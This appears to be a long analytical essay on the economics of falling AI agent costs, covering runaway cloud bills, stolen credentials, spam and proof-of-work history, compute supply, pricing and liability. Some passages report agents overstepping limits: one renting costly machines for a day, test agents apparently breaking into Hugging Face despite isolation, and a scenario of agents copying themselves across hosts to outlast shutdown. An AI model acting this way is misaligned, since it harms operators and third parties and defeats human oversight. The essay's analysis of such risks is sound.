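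The best-documented recent case began on 9 May 2026. An operator had given an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist network that volunteers run mostly on small rented servers. *InfoQ* reports that the agent rented five machines with 48 processors each, along with other equipment, then ran its setup script repeatedly, which duplicated the whole installation. In *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, the network engineer Lan Tian writes that the operator shut the agent down after 24 hours. AWS charged $6,531.30, or about $270 an hour, and later reduced the bill to $1,894. DN42 members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the work.

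The bill had no effect for a day, and ended the run only when a credit card charge alerted the operator to the problem. Cheaper tokens would hardly have changed the outcome, because the money went on rented machines, not the model. The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed", so even a bill of this size did not end the plan. Kelly, of the software company Waxell, cautions that the story relies on Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements, because the original messages are not public.

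Another story has circulated about two agents that kept each other busy for eleven days. PulseAugur's *AI agents cost $47K in runaway loop; observability failed* puts the bill at $47,000 and says that monitoring systems recorded the activity but didn't stop it. No first-hand account seems to be public, so this is much weaker evidence than the DN42 case.

An operator can react sooner by watching what an agent does instead of what it spends. *InfoQ* notes that AWS's activity log records a new server or a call to a model within minutes, a day before the cost appears. A warning based on the log might have caught the DN42 agent when it rented its first oversized machine.

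A much shorter delay can cause overspending when several agents share one budget. Each agent checks the balance, finds enough money and starts work before the balance reflects the others' spending. Khan's catalogue contains eleven cases of this kind. Khan reproduced the error in a test program, which exceeded its budget in all 30 trials. A version that made each agent wait its turn to update the balance never exceeded its budget. Such conflicts are likely to become more common as operators can afford to run more agents at once.

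### When the next step costs its user nothing

In all these cases, somebody eventually gets a bill for the agent's steps. Under a flat-rate subscription, steps covered by the plan don't add to the bill, so it no longer signals how much the agent is doing. Several other arrangements also remove this signal.

The simplest case is an open-weight model running on a computer the operator already owns. Suppose the computer uses 500 watts, electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the agent takes a step every ten seconds. An hour of work then costs 7.5 cents, and a step costs about a fiftieth of a cent. An agent with an even chance at a $20 task should still give up after about 166 failures under the rule from the opening section, which takes less than half an hour. An agent without such a rule could continue for a month and add about $54 to the household's electricity bill. The bill would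 not show which part came from the failed run.

A company with a queue of jobs for its own machines loses useful work whenever a stuck agent occupies one, so it probably notices sooner than a hobbyist whose computer would otherwise be idle. Owning the hardware also limits how fast the agent can act. In the example, it can't take more than 8,640 steps a day, whereas an agent on rented machines can multiply its speed by renting more of them.

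A model's developer is in a similar position on a far larger scale. Each run uses chips that could serve paying customers or train the next model, but managers usually weigh this trade-off when they plan a project rather than at every step. Developers may also want to set a high budget when they test what a model can do, because a low one could hide some of its abilities.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's investigation, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Compute costs evidently didn't prevent activity on this scale, and higher prices might not have either, since a developer testing the limits of its own model expects to spend heavily.

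Somebody who uses another person's account pays nothing for computing, however much it costs. *InfoQ* describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Thieves copied its access keys and ran up $14,000 in charges in one day by using Claude models through Amazon's Bedrock service. The agency had only experimented with a chatbot on a small, cheap model, but its keys gave access to every model on Bedrock. For the thieves, c in the opening section's formula was zero, so any use with a positive return was worthwhile. They could also sell the access to others without running any machines.

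This theft was easy to notice because one day cost about a thousand times as much as a normal month. A thief who used only 50 cents' worth a day would have doubled the monthly bill, which a busy owner might overlook for some time. As prices fall, 50 cents buys more steps, so thieves can do more with a stolen account before the owner has reason to look.

### Agents that earn their own money

An agent with its own income would not depend on anybody's willingness to pay. The condition for this, which the opening section gave in words, is in the notation of Qu and colleagues

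E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where E[R] is the expected revenue over a period such as a week. The costs on the right are inference, tools, rented computers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts.

No agent that Qu and colleagues discuss has clearly met this condition for long. They cite a 2025 report of an agent that wrote and published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in revenue within a week. The paper doesn't say what the agent cost to run, so its profit is unknown. They also mention MiniMax M2.5, a model whose developer reports running costs of about $1 an hour in some configurations. At that rate, a week of continuous work would cost $168. An agent using that model would have $32 a week left for other expenses if it could earn as much as the blogging agent and keep attracting readers.

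The blog posts also show how the price of inference can determine whether such an agent survives. Each post earned at most ten cents. At the prices in the opening section, writing 3,000 tokens costs nine cents with GPT-5.5 and about a quarter of a cent with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Almost any other cost would make an agent using GPT-5.5 lose money, while one using V4 Pro could spend several times as much on reading and rewriting as on the post itself and still make a profit.

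Better-paid work has so far been too difficult for agents. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects such as architectural designs and computer games, on which agents completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. If a project pays $200, one success in forty attempts brings in an average of $5 per attempt, so the agent loses money if an attempt costs more than that. The result dates from 2025, and current agents would probably do better. But the calculation also ignores the fact that a freelancer who fails most clients soon stops getting work.

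Qu and colleagues point out that whoever hosts an agent can shut it down, even if it can pay its bills. The agent could get around this by renting computers from several companies and starting copies of itself on them. It would then persist as long as it started new copies faster than others shut them down. Cheaper computing would let it start more copies with the same income, but each copy would still need a company willing to host it.

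## What happened elsewhere when sending a message or a request became almost free?

An agent that costs little to run can keep sending messages and requests for a long time, and somebody else has to deal with them. People faced the same problem when email made it almost free to write to a stranger and internet telephony did the same for phone calls. More recently, language models have made bug reports and grant applications easy to produce. In each case, the money and effort needed to send something fell much faster than the effort needed to read or answer it.

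### Email

In the 2000s, an American company paid roughly $250 to $1,000 to mail advertisements to a thousand households, or at least 25 cents each. Spammers reportedly charged a little under $80 to send a million emails, which is less than a hundredth of a cent each and less than 1/3,000 of the price of a letter. If a sale earns $100, a company paying these prices breaks even when one in 400 of the 25-cent letters leads to a sale, or about one in 1.25 million emails.

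Laurie and Clayton (2004) cite an industry estimate in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* that 65% of all email was spam in June 2004. They calculate that the average user received about 80 spam messages and 45 legitimate ones a day. Recipients and their employers bore most of the cost. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. By these estimates, spam cost other people about $100 for each dollar of revenue, even counting only American costs.

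Twelve years before Laurie and Clayton wrote, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* that sending a message should take computing time. The sender's computer would solve a puzzle based on the message, the time and the recipient's address, and the recipient's mail program would discard any message without a valid and recent solution. One of them had come back from a short vacation to 241 messages. They doubted that a law could define junk mail, and they feared that charging postage would discourage notes between friends.

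Such a puzzle has to be moderately hard to solve and very easy to check. Solving a thousand of them must also take about a thousand times as long as solving one, or bulk senders would get a discount. The simplest of Dwork and Naor's puzzles gives the sender a number x and a large prime p, and asks for a y such that

y² ≡ x (mod p)

which means that y² and x leave the same remainder when divided by p. Checking an answer takes one multiplication. With a 1,024-bit prime, finding the answer takes about a thousand or more by any method they knew. They suggested ten seconds to solve a puzzle and a hundredth of a second to check it as an example. At ten seconds each, a computer can send 8,640 messages a day, far more than a person writes.

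Dwork and Naor also planned exceptions. Recipients could keep a list of frequent correspondents whose mail needed no puzzle. A central authority would hold a secret shortcut for solving the puzzles and could, for a fee, use it to approve wanted bulk mail, such as a conference announcement.

Adam Back later invented a similar system, Hashcash, which needs no central authority. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. The sender's computer hashes the recipient's address, the date and a number together, changing the number until the hash begins with k zeros. Each try succeeds with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the sender needs 2ᵏ tries on average. The recipient can check the result with a single hash. With k = 20 the sender needs about a million tries, and each further zero doubles the work.

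### Why no puzzle was hard enough

Laurie and Clayton calculated how long the puzzle would have to take. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists, which they exempted. If each email requires T seconds of computing, a machine running around the clock can send at most 86,400/T a day.

They first considered a spammer who buys computers. Each would cost about $1 a day: 50 cents for the machine ($500 spread over a thousand days), 25 cents for electricity and up to 25 cents for the connection. A spammer earning 0.005 cents per email would have to send 20,000 emails a day from each machine to break even. If each email required a puzzle that took the machine just over four seconds to solve, it could not send that many.

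But spammers could raise their prices. They had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per email. At the response rate Laurie and Clayton assumed, three sales per 100,000 emails, an advertiser could afford this if each sale earned at least $33. Mortgage leads were worth $50 at the time, and some companies charged $59.95 for fake medicines that cost $2.50 to make. At 0.1 cents per email, sending 2,000 emails a day would cover a machine's costs and leave $1 for the spammer's labour. To limit a machine to that number, the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds.

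Spammers could also avoid paying for computing by hijacking other people's computers, as the thieves in the previous section did with cloud accounts. Laurie and Clayton assumed a million hijacked machines and aimed to cut spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate mail. Meeting that target would limit each machine to 250 emails a day, so each email would need a puzzle that takes almost six minutes to solve.

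| Spammer's situation | Highest tolerable number of emails per machine per day | Time per puzzle | Multiple of average honest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys computers, charges 0.005 cents | 20,000 | 4.3 seconds | 333 |
| Buys computers, charges 0.1 cents | 2,000 | 43 seconds | 33 |
| Hijacks a million computers | 250 | 346 seconds | 4 |

Spammers would buy fast machines, while honest senders would use the ones they already had. Even with the fairest puzzles then known, the slowest computers took four times as long as the fastest, which reduces the margin from 33 to 8.

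Margins of 8 and 4 are too small because some honest people send far more email than the average. Laurie and Clayton examined one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that 0.62% sent more than eight times the average and 1.56% sent more than four times. The hourly figures were worse, because a hijacked machine can solve puzzles all night, while an honest user may switch on a computer just before sending a batch of email. The strictest limit was about 11 emails an hour, which would have delayed 13% of legitimate users.

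This argument applies at any price of computing. If chips become a hundred times faster, the puzzle can be made a hundred times harder, but people with old computers then wait longer. A puzzle works only if honest senders have much more computing per message than spammers do, and cheaper computing doesn't change that ratio when both groups benefit equally.

The argument assumes that every sender faces the same puzzle. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* therefore proposes requiring the computation only for messages that a filter already suspects. Adam Back replied to Laurie and Clayton that he was using Hashcash so that filters would block fewer legitimate messages, and wasn't requiring it from everyone. In both versions, the filter decides which messages are suspicious, and the puzzle only lets honest senders correct the filter's mistakes.

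### Twelve million emails for one sale

In the spring of 2008, computer scientists measured how much spam earned. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked PCs, and changed the links in some of its emails to lead to a harmless copy of the advertised online pharmacy. Over 26 days, Storm sent the altered emails to about 348 million addresses. Mail servers accepted an estimated 83 million of them, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy something.

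The emails produced one sale for every 12.4 million sent. The purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or less than a thousandth of a cent per email. Sending that many emails at the market price would have cost more than $25,000, so the researchers suspected Storm's owners were running the pharmacy campaign themselves. They estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the network and that the whole campaign took in around $7,000 a day. They warned against applying the results to other kinds of spam.

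The revenue was so low that even an easy puzzle would have deterred a spammer who paid for computing. If a computer costs $1 a day, as Laurie and Clayton assumed, one second of its time costs 0.0012 cents, which is more than each of these emails earned. But Storm ran on hijacked machines. A one-second puzzle would hardly have slowed them down, because it would have limited each machine to 86,400 emails a day, and Laurie and Clayton's provider had found that hijacked machines sent about 21,000 a day on average.

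Filtering kept most of the spam away from readers. About three-quarters of Storm's pharmacy emails failed before a mail server accepted them, some because the address didn't exist and some because the server refused mail from known spam sources. A single widely used blacklist included 81% of the machines that reported deliveries. Machines added to the list after receiving their first orders typically appeared on it within an hour and a half.

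Further filters sorted the messages that got through. In the researchers' test accounts, fewer than one pharmacy email in 10,000 reached a Gmail or Yahoo inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox. A commercial filter in their own department let through about one in 760. These figures come from one campaign, so they are weak evidence of which filter was better in general, but all four blocked nearly all of the emails.

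Spam still made up 45% of global email traffic in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky (2026). The share seems lower than in 2004, though companies count spam differently. Email remains usable because a filter can check a message almost as cheaply as a spammer can send it. The people who run mail servers pay for the filters, so the burden has moved from readers to them rather than back to senders.

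### Automated phone calls

Companies that made automated sales calls once needed banks of phone lines and paid long-distance charges. With internet telephony, a single computer can place thousands of calls at once, often for a cent a minute or less, and display a false caller number. At a cent a minute, a call costs a tenth of a cent if the person hangs up after six seconds.

YouMail, which sells call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received about 30 billion automated calls in 2017 and more than 58 billion in 2019. These totals include calls that people want, such as appointment reminders. Many people stopped answering unknown numbers, which made it harder for doctors and schools to reach them.

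American regulators responded by trying to make callers identifiable. From the end of June 2021, the Federal Communications Commission required large phone companies to use a system called STIR/SHAKEN on the internet-based parts of their networks. The caller's phone company attaches a digital signature showing how far the company can vouch for the caller's right to use the displayed number. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use it when deciding whether to block the call or label it suspicious.

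The volume of calls did not fall. YouMail estimated about 50 billion in 2021 and 55 billion in 2023. A valid signature doesn't show that the caller is honest, and a fraudster can rent real numbers and have the calls signed. Older parts of the phone network also can't carry the signature, so it may get lost on the way.

Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024. Authentication may have contributed by making calls easier to trace. During the same years, regulators also took action against companies that let illegal calls into the network, and phone companies blocked more calls. Some people may have stopped reporting. As with email, total volume is a poor measure of how much unwanted traffic people notice.

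### Reports and applications

Writing a plausible security report used to take skill and time. In 2019, the volunteers behind curl, a free data-transfer program built into many other products, began paying for reports of security flaws. According to Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, the team used to confirm more than 15% of the reports as real flaws, but fewer than 5% in 2025. The team therefore went from reading fewer than seven reports for each real flaw to reading more than 20.

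Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours. Even at the low end of those estimates, finding each real flaw now took more than 30 hours of work, up from ten or less. He estimated in mid-2025 that about a fifth of the reports were worthless AI output, so AI may not explain the whole decline.

The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. This lowers v, the value of success, in the opening section's condition for acting, p·v > c + k, instead of raising the cost. It makes mass reporting less attractive however cheap computing becomes, but it also removes the reward for people who find real flaws.

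Research funders can't remove the reward for applying, because their purpose is to give out money. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, announced that it would accept at most six applications a year from any lead researcher, starting that September. It had found that one researcher submitted more than 40 in a single round. NIH said few researchers applied more than six times a year, so the cap mainly affects extreme cases.

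*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) collects similar examples from research and patents. Authors who started using language models wrote between 24% and 89% more preprints, depending on their field and background. In 2026 arXiv, a website where researchers publish papers before peer review, limited each person to two submissions a month. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting, but one month of data isn't enough to establish the cause or show that the higher level lasted.

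Naito also models what happens to the people who have to read all this. Their workload W is the number of submissions times the time each one takes to review. If W grows by a fraction g each year and the reviewers' capacity C stays fixed, the workload exceeds capacity after

t = ln(C/W₀) / ln(1 + g)

years, where W₀ is the workload at the start. If the workload grows by 30% a year and reviewers start with twice the capacity they need, they run out after 2.6 years. Doubling the staff gains another 2.6 years. Slowing the growth to 14% a year would gain about the same time with the original staff. At 30% growth, each further doubling of the staff again gains only 2.6 years, whereas if a limit on submissions stopped the workload from growing at all, the original staff would always be enough.

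The model rests on assumed growth rates, and Naito calls its central constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis. Growth at a constant rate also can't continue forever. Still, the model helps explain why spam filtering doesn't carry over easily from email to patents. Software can discard spam in a fraction of a second, and a mistake usually does little damage. A patent examiner has to take responsibility for each decision, so the cost of review falls much more slowly than the cost of writing an application.

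### The return of proof-of-work

Small websites have revived Dwork and Naor's idea as a defense against crawlers, which copy web pages automatically, often to collect text for AI models. A crawler can request thousands of pages at almost no cost, while the site's owner pays for the server and the data traffic. In January 2025 the programmer Xe Iaso released Anubis, a program that makes a visitor's browser solve a Hashcash-style puzzle before loading a page. Iaso wrote it after Amazon's crawler overloaded Iaso's server.

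The puzzle worked well at first. GNOME, which develops free desktop software, installed Anubis on its code-hosting site. Over two and a half hours in March 2025, only about 3% of 81,000 requests got past the puzzle. The rest presumably came mostly from crawlers, though some people with old or unusual browsers may also have failed.

The puzzle costs too little to explain this success. A common setting requires a hash that starts with four zeros in base 16, which takes 16⁴, or 65,536, tries on average. A processor that makes two million tries a second finds one in about 0.03 seconds. If an hour of processor time costs five cents, a million solutions cost about 46 cents. The crawler also doesn't need a new solution for each page, since a visitor who solves one puzzle can use the site for days.

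More likely, most crawlers failed because their software couldn't run the puzzle program at all. Updating the crawler removes that obstacle. In August 2025 the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that AI crawlers could now solve Anubis puzzles. Site owners could make the puzzles harder, but they would then face Laurie and Clayton's problem, because a visitor with an old phone would have to wait much longer than a crawler in a data centre.

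### How agents differ from spam

An agent's step still costs much more than a spam email. At the prices in the opening section, writing 3,000 tokens with DeepSeek's V4 Pro costs about a quarter of a cent, roughly 30 times what spammers charged per email in 2008. With GPT-5.5, it costs more than 1,000 times the spammers' price. At a quarter of a cent per message and $100 per sale, one message in 40,000 must lead to a sale to cover the computing, whereas only one in 12.4 million did for Storm. An operator who pays for the agent therefore can't yet send messages as indiscriminately as Storm's owners did without losing money.

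The gap almost disappears for a short message that needs no research. V4 Flash, DeepSeek's cheaper model, can write a 300-token email for less than a hundredth of a cent, about the same as the old price of sending one. The sender still pays for delivery, but can now tailor each email to its recipient. Filters that look for many copies of the same text would then find fewer matches, though blacklists of sending machines would work as before.

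Recipients also want much of what agents produce, and many steps have no outside recipient. When a programmer's agent reads and edits files on the programmer's own computer, it uses nobody else's time. A uniform charge on every step would burden this work as much as it burdens spam, much as requiring the same puzzle for every email would have burdened honest people who send a lot of email.

Even the curl project has benefited from AI-assisted reports. In autumn 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent its developers a long list of suspected faults he had found with AI tools, and they made about 50 corrections as a result. They would have missed those faults if they had rejected every AI-assisted report.

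## Can the cost of an action really approach zero?

The cost of writing a short sales email can keep falling towards zero while the cost of the average task does not, because operators move on to better models and harder work.

The newest models have not become cheaper. Tunguz notes that the output price of Google's flagship Gemini model rose from $1.50 to $12 per million tokens over four generations. In *The Headless Firm*, a paper on how agents may change the size of companies, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) expect computing to remain a significant expense for important decisions, because people buy more reasoning when tokens get cheaper. The research firm Gartner warns that coding agents are becoming more expensive than the developers they replace, according to Best Practice AI's news digest, *AI Intelligence Brief* (2026). By Ord's figures, an agent can cost more than a developer when it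 works near the limit of its ability, but it costs far less on easy work.

Suppose an operator's agents take 90% of their steps with the cheapest adequate model and 10% with the newest one. Both cost one cent a step at first. The cheap model's price then falls tenfold a year, while the newest model's price stays the same. The average step costs 0.19 cents after one year, 0.11 after two and 0.10 after three. It can't fall much further, because the steps that use the newest model now account for almost all of the cost. Mass messaging needs only the cheap model, so its cost can keep falling with the price of a fixed level of ability.

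### How many agents the chips can support

Every step an agent takes needs time on a chip, so the supply of chips limits total agent activity. Li and Bye (2026) estimate this limit for Epoch AI in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They start from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, because it limits how many chips manufacturers can make. According to Epoch AI, the four largest chip designers used over 90% of this memory in 2025.

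Li and Bye use the memory shipments projected for 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many AI agents could run at the same time. They convert the shipments into an equivalent number of Nvidia GB300 chips, then convert the chips into agents using tests of how fast such chips run models. Their estimate, given in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, is 33 to 171 million agents on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. If they ran around the clock, the frontier agents would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million people with a 40-hour week. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that OpenAI alone could deploy about 7 million digital workers.

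The estimate describes what the hardware could do, and actual use may be much lower. Li and Bye warn that delays in building data centres could keep some chips from being used. Companies will also use some capacity to train models or do other work.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) makes it possible to count steps as well as agents. It estimates how many output tokens per second all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could have produced at the end of 2025 with Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. Each request in the estimate produces 1,000 output tokens. If one request counts as one step,

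steps per day = (output tokens per second ÷ 1,000) × 86,400

| Tokens read per step | End of 2025 | End of 2027, hardware growth only | End of 2027, with better algorithms too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.7 trillion | 20 trillion | 180 trillion |
| 25,000 | 520 billion | 6 trillion | 54 trillion |
| 128,000 | 43 billion | 500 billion | 4.5 trillion |

The third column applies the article's growth rate of 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a similar rate for total computing capacity, 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The last column also applies the threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better algorithms, which would raise the limit ninefold in two years without any extra chips. Longer histories lower the limit. Reading 16 times as much text per step cuts the number of steps to a fortieth, which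 cancels about three years of hardware growth.

The figures for long histories are probably too low for agents, because the calculation treats every request as new text, but agents take most of their input from a cache. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses a newer index designed for agents. According to iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. Growth of 4.6-fold a year would almost double the figures in the third column.

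Epoch AI does not expect that pace to last. According to its model, a GB300 can do eight times as much agent work as the older H200, but the GB300's successor, the VR200, will do only about 2.2 times as much as a GB300. The index also measures potential output, and iXBT reports that GB300 chips processed about half as much as the index predicted in a test with Kimi K3.

The estimate of agent numbers implies a similar number of steps. An agent that writes 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch AI considers acceptable, takes 29 seconds to write a 1,000-token step. Between 33 and 171 million such agents could take 100 to 520 billion steps a day if they spent no time waiting for tools.

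A limit this high does little to protect the people who receive the output. At the end of 2025, 1% of the capacity for short steps would have been enough to write 17 billion messages a day, or about two for every person on Earth.

### What a shortage does to prices

Demand could still outgrow supply. Epoch AI estimates demand at current prices at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year. The estimate is rough. It draws on Google's token counts, for example, and on what would happen if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as staff at Apple or Meta. For steps that read 25,000 tokens, the Blackwell chips could supply 6 billion output tokens a second. If supply S grows 3.4-fold a year and demand D tenfold, demand catches up after

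t = ln(S/D) / ln(10/3.4)

years, which is between five months and just over three years from the end of 2025.

After that, the price has to rise until people want no more tokens than the chips can produce. With the price elasticity ε from the section on demand, the price of tokens from a model of a given size would rise each year by a factor of

(10/3.4)^(1/ε)

This factor is 2.7 if ε is 1.1 and 8.7 if ε is 0.5. If better algorithms also cut the model size needed for the same work to a third each year, the price of a fixed ability would fall slightly in the first case and almost triple in the second. These factors are probably too high, because part of the tenfold growth came from falling prices and from small models becoming more useful.

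Many signs pointed to a shortage of computing capacity in 2026. In July, Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company Alphabet said that "we continue to be supply constrained", and Andy Jassy of Amazon expected to lack capacity in 2027 as well, according to Tunguz. Saanya Ojha reports in *The Compute Crunch* that the price of Blackwell chips rose by 48% in about two months and that CoreWeave, which rents out computing, raised its prices by 20%. Best Practice AI mentions emergency warnings about American power grid capacity as demand from data centres grew.

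The shortage could last for years. According to Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, building a data centre takes 18 to 36 months and expanding chip production takes about 24. Ken Huang, in *Agentic AI*, predicts that most business buyers will see little relief from the memory shortage before late 2027 or 2028. Companies also can't keep increasing their spending at the same rate, since it was already approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026, according to Epoch AI.

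Even so, American businesses paid much less per token in September 2026 than in March, partly because they switched to cheaper models. Efficiency gains can offset a large rise in chip costs. At Emberson and Roodman's rate of 13-fold a year, the price of a fixed level of ability falls by 35% in two months, which would almost exactly offset a 48% rise in chip costs. At fivefold a year, the lower of Gundlach and colleagues' rates, the price would rise by 13% in those two months, then fall again once chip costs levelled off.

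A shortage also affects some hours more than others. In *What It Actually Costs to Run Intelligence at Scale*, a talk hosted by WEKA, which sells data storage for AI, a speaker puts the daily variation in on-demand chip rents at 20% to 30%. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has lowered its quotas at peak times and encouraged customers to use its models at other hours. Xing points out that tokens, like electricity, can't be stored, so unused capacity at night is lost. An agent without a deadline can wait for off-peak hours, so a shortage puts less pressure on an agent that has a month to try passwords than on a programmer who needs an answer now.

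### Do providers sell below cost?

If today's prices are subsidized, they could rise even without a shortage. A price is subsidized in this sense if it is lower than the cost of producing one more token, excluding the cost of training the model. Because of training costs, a company can lose money overall and still earn something on every token.

Xing claims that token prices are typically far below this marginal cost because providers with spare capacity are competing for customers, but gives no cost figures. The claim also fits poorly with the shortages of 2026, since a provider with more customers than it can serve gains little by selling at a loss.

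Other evidence suggests that providers make money on inference. Best Practice AI's *AI's next phase is a squeeze between capital intensity and price collapse* (2026) cites leaked financial data that point to high gross margins, meaning that much of the revenue is left after the direct cost of running the models. The digest adds that training remains expensive. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's gross margin on its GPT models is about 50%, in which case OpenAI could halve its prices without losing money on each token.

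The article estimates that a rack of 72 GB200 chips can produce 400,000 output tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 when requests are short. At the model's list price of $4 per million output tokens, a fully used rack would earn about $5,760 an hour before counting revenue from input tokens. That is $80 per chip, far more than such chips rent for. A real rack is often partly idle and handles longer requests, so its margin would be much smaller. The article's guess is that Kimi K2.6 sells for close to what it costs to run.

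The same figures show that the physical minimum is small. If the rack uses 120 kilowatts and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, power costs $12 an hour. At 400 steps a second, that is less than a thousandth of a cent per step. So nearly all of the price of a short step goes to chips, buildings, staff and profit, and much of that can still fall.

If a provider sold tokens at half their cost, ending the subsidy would double the price once. If the price of a given level of ability fell fivefold a year, it would return to its earlier level in about five months. At Zhu's rate of decline of 40% a year, this would take 16 months.

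Flat-rate subscriptions are more likely to be subsidized. Replacing a subscription with metered billing, as GitHub did for Copilot, raises the marginal cost of a step from zero to the full list price once any included credits run out. That affects an agent's persistence far more than a doubling of the price would.

Developers have to recover their training costs, which could also keep prices above the cost of running a model. Open-weight models limit how far developers can raise prices to do this, because the companies that host those models have no training costs to recover. If developers found publishing open-weight models unprofitable and stopped releasing new ones, the price of future abilities might fall more slowly, though the models already published would stay cheap.

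### Paid tools and human review

Some of an action's costs besides inference, such as renting machines for an agent's experiments, also fall as computing gets cheaper. But a company that sells credit reports or legal records charges what its customers are willing to pay, and it could even raise its fee when cheaper computing makes each query more profitable for the agent's operator.

The fee remains when computing gets cheaper, like the other costs in the opening section's email example. But it limits only agents that need that data and can't find the same facts on a free website.

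Human review costs more than inference. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends 30 seconds on an action, the check adds 50 cents, about 200 times what DeepSeek's V4 Pro charges to write 3,000 tokens. At that pace, a reviewer can check 960 actions in an eight-hour day. An agent that runs around the clock and takes an action every ten seconds would need nine full-time reviewers to check everything it does.

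Operators therefore reserve human review for actions with consequences outside their own systems, and some governments want this. According to The AI Report, guidelines that two Japanese ministries issued in March 2026 changed human involvement from "encouraged" to required for agents that take external actions. The added cost depends on how carefully people review. A reviewer who clicks "approve" after three seconds adds five cents instead of 50 and probably catches few errors.

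Software can do some of the checking. Klein and Wieczorek model the cost of checking a task that involves k agents or services as

b·k^γ + d·q·k²

where b and d are unit costs. The first term is for checks on each part separately. These grow more slowly than the number of parts if the operator can reuse the same tests, which makes γ less than 1. The second term is for checks that the parts agree with one another, and q is the share of parts that have to agree. If b and d are one cent, γ is 0.5 and q is 0.1, checking a task with five parts costs about 5 cents and checking one with 20 parts costs 44 cents. Klein and Wieczorek chose the form of the equation for convenience and haven't measured γ. Cheaper computing would lower b and d wherever software does the checking, but not where a person has to.

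### Does liability set a minimum?

An operator has a reason to pay for review if it would have to pay for the agent's mistakes. Klein and Wieczorek argue that this liability puts a permanent floor under the cost of consequential actions. In the notation used here, their marginal cost of an action is

c + e·r

where c is the computing cost, e the probability of an error and r what the error costs whoever is liable. If an agent approves payments of $10,000, makes a mistake in 1% of them and each mistake loses the whole amount, expected liability is $100 a payment. Next to that, a few cents of computing hardly matter.

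The argument is sound for a company that customers can sue, but Klein and Wieczorek, who founded a company that builds infrastructure for business agents, give no data on actual liability costs. The floor is also less permanent than they claim, because it falls as agents become more reliable. At one mistake in 10,000 payments, the expected liability is $1 per payment.

Liability also doesn't discourage large transactions as such, because the gain usually grows with the size of the transaction too. Suppose that a correct action earns v and an error costs λ times v. Once computing is almost free, the action is worthwhile if

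(1 − e)·v > e·λ·v, or e < 1/(1 + λ)

The break-even error rate does not depend on the transaction's value, v. If an error costs ten times what a correct action earns, the agent is worth using as long as it makes mistakes less than about 9% of the time, whether the transaction is worth $10 or $10,000. Liability thus screens out unreliable agents, which makes it a better-targeted limit than the price of computing.

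It works only if the operator expects to pay. Let s be the probability that the injured party finds the operator and wins a claim, and let W be the most the operator can pay. The expected liability is then

s·e·min(r, W)

For the $10,000 payments with a 1% error rate, the operator's expected liability is $100 per payment if it always compensates victims in full. That drops to $1 if only one victim in a hundred wins a claim, and to five cents if the operator also has only $500 to pay with. An operator in a country whose courts ignore foreign claims may expect to pay nothing. The harm is the same in every case, but an operator who can't be traced has no financial reason to have anyone check the agent's work.

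Klein and Wieczorek assume that the agent's vendor includes the cost of errors in its price, like an insurance premium. An operator who can't be found would then still pay for liability through the vendor. This doesn't work when the operator runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because there is no vendor to charge the premium. A thief who uses a stolen account also avoids the premium, which the account's owner pays.

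Deliberate harm is even harder to deter through liability. The fraud attempt in the opening section had a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing in $5,000. Penalties alone would make it unprofitable only if the expected penalty for a successful fraud exceeded $5,000. If the authorities catch one fraudster in a hundred, the penalty has to be more than $500,000, which few fraudsters could pay. Prison can deter people who have no money, but only if somebody can identify and reach them.

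Very small harms escape liability even when whoever caused them is known. The unwanted email in the opening section wasted five cents' worth of its recipient's attention. Nobody sues over five cents, so the sender's expected legal cost is zero unless a regulator or a group lawsuit combines millions of such losses.

### Which actions could become nearly free

| Action | Main cost once computing is cheap | Nearly free? |
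|---|---|---|
| Reading or editing the operator's own files | almost none | yes |
| Writing to strangers or making requests to open websites | delivery and network charges | yes, unless the recipient's side adds a cost |
| Looking something up in a paid database | the seller's fee | no |
| Signing a contract for a company that can be sued | review and liability | only if errors become rare |
| Taking the same step for an operator nobody can trace | almost none | yes |
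| Work at the limit of what the newest models can do | computing | not while it is new |

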